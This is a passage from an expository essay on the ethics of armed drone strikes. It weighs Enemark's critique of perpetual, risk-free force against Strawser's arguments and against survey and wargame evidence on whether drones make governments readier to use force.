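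In Enemark's view, this arrangement puts the lives of American combatants at home above those of foreign non-combatants, contrary to the spirit of the principle of discrimination. He acknowledged that an individual operator may follow the principle scrupulously. But he argued that the usual excuse for unintended civilian deaths is less convincing for a whole programme that keeps one side's combatants safe and regularly endangers the other side's civilians when it works as designed.

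Suppose, using invented numbers, that each strike independently has a 5 percent chance of killing an innocent person. Any one strike will probably kill nobody innocent, but the chance that 50 strikes will kill at least one innocent person is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92 percent. An official who approves the whole programme therefore can't say that he expected nobody innocent to die, even though an official who approves a single strike can.

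This is true of almost anything dangerous that people do often enough. A hospital that performs thousands of operations knows that some patients will die of them, but it doesn't intend those deaths. If the likely good of each strike justified a 5 percent risk, carrying out 50 such strikes would not by itself make the programme unjustified. Repetition matters because a government learns from it how its method goes wrong, and can then correct it or not. Enemark came round to a similar view in 2021.

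The word "transfer" is also too strong for some cases. If a crewed aircraft would otherwise have dropped the same bomb, using a drone transfers no risk to anyone. It transfers risk only if the government would otherwise have sent soldiers who could tell civilians from targets at close range, as the United States did for Osama bin Laden in 2011, or would have used non-violent means.

### Sparing one's own side

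Bradley Strawser, an American philosopher, thinks that a state is obliged to use drones in some circumstances. He argued in 2010 that it is wrong to order people to take a potentially lethal risk if they could achieve the same good without it. For example, an army that has a robot for defusing bombs should not send a soldier to do it by hand. Similarly, if a strike is justified, and a drone can carry it out as justly as a crewed aircraft could, sending a pilot puts the pilot at unnecessary risk.

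Strawser adds that an operator who does not need to defend himself should be better able to act justly. Enemark takes this seriously, and quotes a member of a British drone crew who describes watching a man dig behind a building before dawn. A soldier on the ground thought the man was planting a bomb and began seeking permission to strike. The crew disagreed, kept watching for an hour, and saw at first light that he was sowing seed. A soldier who had come across him in the dark might well have fired.

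However, drone operators who are in no danger and have time to watch can still misjudge what they see. In August 2021, as the last American troops were leaving Afghanistan, the US military followed an aid worker's car around Kabul for about eight hours, mistook him for a terrorist, and killed him and nine members of his family with a drone strike at his home.

Strawser's principle is hard to reject within its limits. It concerns how to carry out a strike that is already justified, not whether a strike should take place or how long a campaign should last. Enemark could accept it and still object to perpetual force. They disagree over whether danger to one's own side has value as a restraint on governments, which depends on evidence about how governments behave.

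Supporters also claim that drones harm fewer civilians than other weapons. Obama said "with great certainty" that the rate of civilian casualties in drone operations was far lower than in conventional war. Enemark replies that some weapons, such as pistols and bayonets, can be more discriminate still if their users accept the danger of getting close. More importantly, he argues, the comparison matters only if the government would otherwise have used the other weapon. If it was never going to shell a village, the fact that shelling would have killed more people is no defence of a drone strike there.

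This second reply works well against comparisons with American bombers, which were never likely to attack Waziristan openly. It works less well against Fair's comparison with the Pakistani army's offensives, which did take place. But Fair still has to show that drones replaced some of the army's operations, and the two often went on side by side.

### The right to life over a long campaign

In 2014, Enemark argued that the strikes fit none of the usual categories, which left no moral rules that clearly applied to them. Yet he condemned them partly for violating discrimination, which is a rule of war. In *The enduring problem of 'grey' drone violence*, he looked for a firmer basis for judging them.

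Enemark first rejects two labels that other critics had used. Several scholars called the strikes terrorism because they terrified whole communities. Enemark agrees that they did, but he defines terrorism as violence against civilian targets for a political purpose, and he finds little evidence that the United States deliberately targeted civilians. The closest cases are "double tap" strikes, in which a drone reportedly fired again at people who came to help the wounded. He accepts that such attacks could count as terrorism, but not that they make the whole programme terrorist.

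Other critics called the strikes imperialism and compared them with British air policing in the 1920s, when the Royal Air Force bombed villages in Iraq and on the frontier that later became part of Pakistan. But Britain was governing Iraq and wanted its oil, whereas the United States has not used drones to govern Waziristan, Somalia or Yemen or to take anything from them. Enemark therefore calls the violence "quasi-imperialistic", meaning a thin domination from the air by a state that wants to contain threats and avoid any responsibility for the people below. The law of occupation requires an occupying power to keep public order and provide basic services, but a state that only flies drones overhead does not have these duties and can stay for as long as it likes.

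The label describes the situation well, but the condemnation rests on the right to life. Enemark argues that a long campaign violates it in three ways:

- **It is temporally unnecessary.** There has to be a good reason to kill a person now. Eric Holder, Obama's attorney general, said in 2012 that whether a threat was imminent depended partly on the "window of opportunity" to act. The law professor Rosa Brooks replied that this definition did not require actual imminence. A state that strikes long before an attack also gives up the chance to prevent it without violence.
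- **It is disproportionate over time.** The benefits are doubtful. Most of the dead were low-ranking, the signs that analysts looked for were unreliable, informants could use the drones to settle feuds, and a dead suspect can't be questioned. Meanwhile the danger to everyone else continues.
- **It is eventually indiscriminate.** After years of experience, the government must know that its signature strikes will keep killing innocent people. It therefore has a duty to take more and more care, which includes counting the dead and learning from mistakes. Few investigators could safely visit the sites, so it had little chance to learn.

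The strongest of these charges concerns necessity, but it has little to do with perpetuity, because it applies equally to a campaign's first strike and its four-hundredth. Holder's view also has some merit for a known planner of attacks who may never be found again, though hardly any for a stranger whose behaviour matches a pattern. On proportionality, benefits can accumulate along with harms, so the balance worsens over time only if each strike achieves less than the last or creates new enemies, which Enemark suggests but doesn't establish. The phrase "eventually indiscriminate" stretches the meaning of "indiscriminate", since discrimination concerns whom an attacker aims at. Enemark is describing negligence, which he explains using the philosopher David Rodin's account. Negligence is a better charge than the one he made in 2014, because it doesn't require treating a near-certain death as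 an intended one.

Under the revision, necessity, proportionality and discrimination follow from the right to life, so they apply even to a strike that fits no category. The revised case is also easier to test, because outsiders can see whether a government counts civilian deaths and changes its methods afterwards, but can rarely discover whether it means to fight forever. AFRICOM's decision to stop publishing casualty estimates for Somalia counts against the United States by this standard, however long Washington intends the campaign to last.

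### Rules for drone users

The policy brief *Towards an Armed Drone Code of Ethics* set out eight model principles for the responsible use of armed drones, going beyond existing law. Enemark (2023), in *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones*, offers five for armed forces to adopt voluntarily:

- **Combined Arms:** a state should deploy armed drones only together with troops on the ground, crewed ships or crewed aircraft.
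- **Urgent Other-Defence:** it should use them only to protect people who face an immediate threat of serious harm.
- **Operator Discretion:** an operator may refuse to take part in a killing that he or she reasonably believes to be wrong.
- **Human Agency:** people, and not artificial intelligence, should keep meaningful control over selecting and attacking targets.
- **High Transparency:** a state should disclose where, why and how it uses armed drones, and with what effects, as far as operational security allows.

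Combined Arms is the most contentious of these. It is meant to stop states from resorting to violence too often, but it may require a government to endanger people who aren't needed for the mission, which Strawser thinks is wrong. It might also achieve little. If allied forces count, the United States could satisfy the principle in Somalia, where the ground troops are Somali, without putting any Americans at risk.

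Urgent Other-Defence would change much more. It would have ruled out the killing of Baitullah Mehsud, and probably most of the strikes in Pakistan, while still allowing a drone to protect Somali soldiers under fire. None of the five principles requires a government to say how its campaign will end. But by Enemark's reasoning, a state that followed Urgent Other-Defence would no longer need to say this, because it would be using force under limits close to those on the police.

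## Whether removing risk makes governments readier to use force

Combined Arms makes sense only if governments that risk their own people are more reluctant to use force. Enemark explained in 2014 why they might be. He used "friction" to mean domestic concern about a campaign's aims and about casualties among a country's own forces, which can slow or stop the campaign. When troops are in danger, their families, friends and fellow citizens have a reason to ask whether the fighting is worth it, and a government that expects this will hesitate. Hardly anyone at home has a personal reason to object when drone operators are safe, so the government can use force sooner, more often and for longer.

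The philosopher John Kaag and the political scientist Sarah Kreps describe a slightly different mechanism, starting from Kant's idea that leaders who answer to their citizens will avoid wars that take those citizens' lives and money. According to Technology and Society's *Drone Warfare (War and Conflict in the Modern World)*, a review of their 2014 book, they argue that the public hardly notices the fighting if soldiers rarely come home dead. Legislators have little reason to intervene either, because anyone who votes against a counterterrorism measure risks blame if an attack follows and gets no credit if none does.

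### Casualties before and during a war

Voters and leaders respond to the deaths they expect among their own troops before a war and, once it is under way, also to the deaths that have happened. Drones remove both, but evidence that expected deaths deter a government from starting a war does not show that actual deaths lead it to end one.

Much of the older research is about wars already in progress. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, sharply after the first losses and more slowly later. A campaign without casualties would presumably avoid that early drop. But the literature surveyed in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018) is divided. James Burk found that support for the American intervention in Somalia had already fallen before the battle that killed eighteen soldiers,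 which is usually blamed for the decline. Boettcher and Cobb argue that losses in Iraq helped keep the war going because many people wanted to ensure that the soldiers had not died in vain.

This last finding counts against Enemark's claim that force without risk is harder to stop. A government that has lost nobody in a drone campaign has no deaths to justify by continuing, so in that respect it should find the campaign easier to abandon. It is unclear whether this effect outweighs the loss of the restraint that risk to its own forces would impose.

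### When readiness is a virtue

In his 2023 book, Enemark examines the claim through the principles of *jus ad bellum*, asking whether drones make violence excessively easy. He does not think being able to go to war easily is wrong in itself, since a government with an urgent just cause ought to act quickly.

Enemark's clearest reason for thinking that removing risk makes governments readier to use force comes from the principle of last resort. The principle requires leaders to be reluctant to choose violence, and the prospect of bereaved families at home helps to make them so. A leader who can send a drone without risking such deaths may strike too quickly and too often. Enemark offers no counterargument to this concern, though he does offer counterarguments when he discusses just cause, proportionality and the prospect of success.

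On the requirement of just cause, Enemark worries that a state will attack people because it can reach them, even if they pose no threat that justifies defensive force. Long-range drones also suit secret operations, which a government can deny. But a government that would not risk its soldiers to save foreigners might still send drones to protect them from a massacre. The journalist Zack Beauchamp and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, whom Walsh and Schulzke quote, say of this lower threshold for using force that "the bug is in fact a feature". Their argument is good when the killers are an armed column on an open road, but weaker when they go from house to house, because a drone crew could do little to stop them.

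To be just, a war must also have a reasonable prospect of success. Leaders might use drones to start a war without risking troops, then find that they can't win it without losing some. But Enemark also suggests that low casualties could help a government stay in a just war long enough to win, when public pressure might otherwise end it too soon. He described the same mechanism in 2014, but now counts it as an advantage. It is an advantage only if the war deserves to continue, so even conclusive proof that drones prolong campaigns would not show that they are harmful.

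### Asking the public

Walsh and Schulzke tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack when no American is in danger. They showed a representative sample of 1,000 adults a mock news story about al-Qaeda training camps in Yemen. Each person read one of three versions, in which the United States planned to attack the camps with drones, bombs from piloted aircraft, or paratroopers. The drone version stated that no American personnel would be at risk. The aircraft version stated that the militants probably had no weapons that could attack the planes. The readers then rated the plan on a seven-point scale, from definitely not attacking to definitely attacking. Walsh and Schulzke also ran the experiment on 1,202 people recruited online.

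People supported using drones modestly more than sending paratroopers. After adjusting for factors such as age, education and party, the odds that a reader gave the strongest support were 28 percent lower for paratroopers than for drones in the representative sample, and about 36 percent lower in the online one. If, hypothetically, 40 percent definitely supported the drone attack, odds 28 percent lower would mean that about 32 percent definitely supported sending paratroopers. Many people supported the attack in all three versions, and support did not differ significantly between drones and piloted aircraft.

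That last result is a problem for Enemark. By his test for war, a pilot flying high above an enemy is in danger and a distant drone operator is not, but the public seems to treat the two alike. If friction depends on the casualties people expect, a country whose enemies can't shoot down its planes may have lost most of that friction before it had armed drones. Walsh and Schulzke similarly think the real problem is the imbalance of power between the two sides.

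They also tested for moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear the cost. About 1,150 people read about a plan for American forces to help Iraqi troops defend a bridge. Half read that the alternatives, such as dropping weapons to the Iraqis or flying in more Iraqi soldiers, were likely to work, and half read that they were unlikely to work. If drones lead people to ignore the principle of last resort, good alternatives should make less difference to those who read about drones. But good alternatives made people between 10 and 20 percent less likely to support the attack, whether it involved drones, piloted aircraft or ground troops.

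This is the most direct evidence against the worry about last resort, but it has two weaknesses. The alternatives were all military, so nobody had to choose between force and diplomacy. Good alternatives also reduced support somewhat more for ground troops than for drones, as the moral hazard theory predicts, though the experiment was too small to rule out chance.

Walsh later cast doubt on the preference for drones as well. People who read that the government has chosen drones may infer, for example, that the conflict would be unusually dangerous for troops, and respond to that instead. McDonald and Walsh (2020), in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force*, therefore ran three experiments that led readers to believe the weather had determined the choice between drones and ground troops. Support for the attack no longer differed between the two.

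This design better isolates the effect of risk. But presidents do not choose weapons according to the weather, and voters can draw inferences from the choice. The 2018 experiments may therefore better indicate how much support a president gains by announcing a drone strike, even if the absence of risk does not cause the gain.

Removing danger to soldiers may also make people care more about foreign civilians. Walsh and Schulzke gave people identical accounts of an attack that killed civilians, after telling some of them to expect an accurate weapon. Those people felt more regret and less satisfaction than people who expected an inaccurate one. The effect was weaker when the accurate weapon came from an aircraft with a pilot on board. In an earlier experiment by Walsh, which Lawfare describes, the prospect of civilian deaths appeared to reduce support more than the prospect of about 25 American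 military casualties. So drones may replace one restraint on using force with another, though people can object to civilian deaths only if they hear about them.

### From opinion to decisions

Even a large effect on public support would not show that governments use force more often. Walsh and Schulzke point out that leaders can defy public opinion if they expect success to vindicate them, as George W. Bush did over Iraq. Their experiments also gave people a clear description of a planned attack, which voters rarely get. This makes the experiments a poor test of Kaag and Kreps's argument, because someone who has just read about a strike can't overlook it.

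The effect on leaders could also be larger than the effect on voters. Several scholars whom Walsh and Schulzke discuss think that American officials overestimate the public's fear of casualties. If they are right, drones could free a president from a largely imaginary constraint, and surveys of the public would not detect this. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg 2022) cites studies that found American presidents and national security officials more likely to support deploying drones than crewed aircraft.

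In 2011 President Obama used the absence of risk to argue that he did not need the approval of Congress to intervene in Libya. The United States sent armed Predators to support allied forces, under a UN Security Council resolution that authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. As Enemark describes the reasoning, the United States was deploying only drones and no personnel to Libya at the time, so the chance of an escalation that would harm American interests was too small to require approval. Enemark objects that Congress lost the opportunity to consent, on behalf of the American people, to the risk that Obama was wrong. He raises this under the principle of right authority, which requires a proper decision-maker to approve a war.

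Here the absence of danger to Americans removed a check on the president, an effect no survey could have shown. This affected who had to approve the operation, but the United States might well have joined its allies even without drones. The case is therefore better evidence for Kaag and Kreps's worry about accountability than for the claim that drones cause wars. Two years later, Obama said that the secrecy of drone strikes could end up "shielding our government from the public scrutiny that a troop deployment invites".

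### After a drone is shot down

A government that has lost a drone may be less willing to use force than one that has lost a pilot. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) recounts how Iran shot down a US Navy RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, on 20 June 2019. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike that might have killed an estimated 150 people. He explained that no one had been in the drone, and that it would have made "a big, big difference" if someone had. The United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead.

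Enemark argues that the principle of proportionality counts in favour of drones here, since losing a machine creates less pressure for a disproportionate war. He also gives Michael Boyle's reply that a government may be readier to risk provoking an enemy when it has no pilot to lose. Both could be true of the same incident. The absence of a crew may have helped to prevent an American strike on Iran, and may also have made the United States more willing to fly near Iran.

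Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, used wargames to study the decision to retaliate. He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response to a fictional country, Katunia, shooting down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an American ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people on board had died.

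None of the four teams that lost a drone proposed a military strike on Katunia. They preferred measures such as diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one team concluded. An officer on one of the three teams that lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." All three of these teams proposed strikes, and two also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies.

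There were only seven teams, but the split was complete. If three of them would have proposed strikes whatever they lost, the probability that all three would be assigned to the crewed-aircraft group by chance was only 1 in 35. The deaths of the crew could still have mattered more than the type of aircraft, so Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American military officers, varying whether the pilot of a crewed aircraft died, was captured or was rescued. On average, the officers favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft in every comparison, even when the pilot was rescued.

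Two real incidents fit this pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it and took no visible action. After Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet the next month, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

The wargames, in which the presence of a crew changed every team's decision, seem to conflict with the later survey experiments, in which danger to troops made no difference. The most likely explanation is that they concern decisions made at different moments. People reading about a planned attack think about soldiers who might die, whereas Lin-Greenberg's teams were responding to an attack that had already happened. The players were also military professionals, who felt a strong duty to recover their dead. Together, the results suggest that removing people from danger affects the first decision to use force less than it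 affects what a government does after an enemy hits back.

However, the wargames did not test whether leaders are readier to send a drone in the first place, because every team began with an American aircraft already in the air. Lin-Greenberg's view that states deploy drones more readily rests on other evidence, which he presents in his book *The Remote Revolution*. MIT SHASS's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, a 2025 article about the book, reports that he used surveys, historical case studies and archives as well as wargames. He concludes that drones have widened the range of situations in which leaders will use military force, but that the resulting confrontations do not necessarily escalate. The article gives the example of Russia, which frequently flew drones into the territory of NATO countries in 2025. Those countries typically tried to shoot the drones down, but when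 three Russian fighter jets entered Estonian airspace that September, NATO intercepted them without trying to shoot them down.

As this example suggests, drones can also make the other side readier to use force. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that leaders might be more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they thought the rival was unlikely to retaliate. Clashes could then become more frequent but individually less dangerous. This would not reassure Enemark much, because his main concern is strikes on people in places such as Waziristan. They have no air force and can seldom shoot down a drone, so a government's restraint after losing one does little to protect them.

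### States that were already fighting

If armed drones make states readier to use force, the effect should become visible as more states acquire them. For about fourteen years after 2001, only Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States used them. By the time Enemark wrote his 2023 book, fourteen states had carried out drone strikes.

The number of strikes by these newer users can't show whether drones make governments readier to use force, because a state that expects to fight has a reason to buy drones. Ethiopia and Nigeria were both in conflicts before they had armed drones. Ethiopia bought them from Turkey and Iran in 2021 to use against rebels in Tigray, and Nigeria's first drone strike, in 2016, hit the insurgent group Boko Haram. To find out whether drones add to the violence, a researcher would have to compare each buyer with a state that had a similar conflict but no drones.

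Even that comparison would not isolate the effect of removing risk. Ethiopia and Nigeria also had soldiers on the ground, so drones reduced the danger to their forces without removing it. If they used more force after buying drones, the reason might simply be that the new weapon was cheap or effective. Enemark's argument best fits a state that attacks from another continent and has nobody of its own near the target, and few states besides the United States have been able to fight that way.
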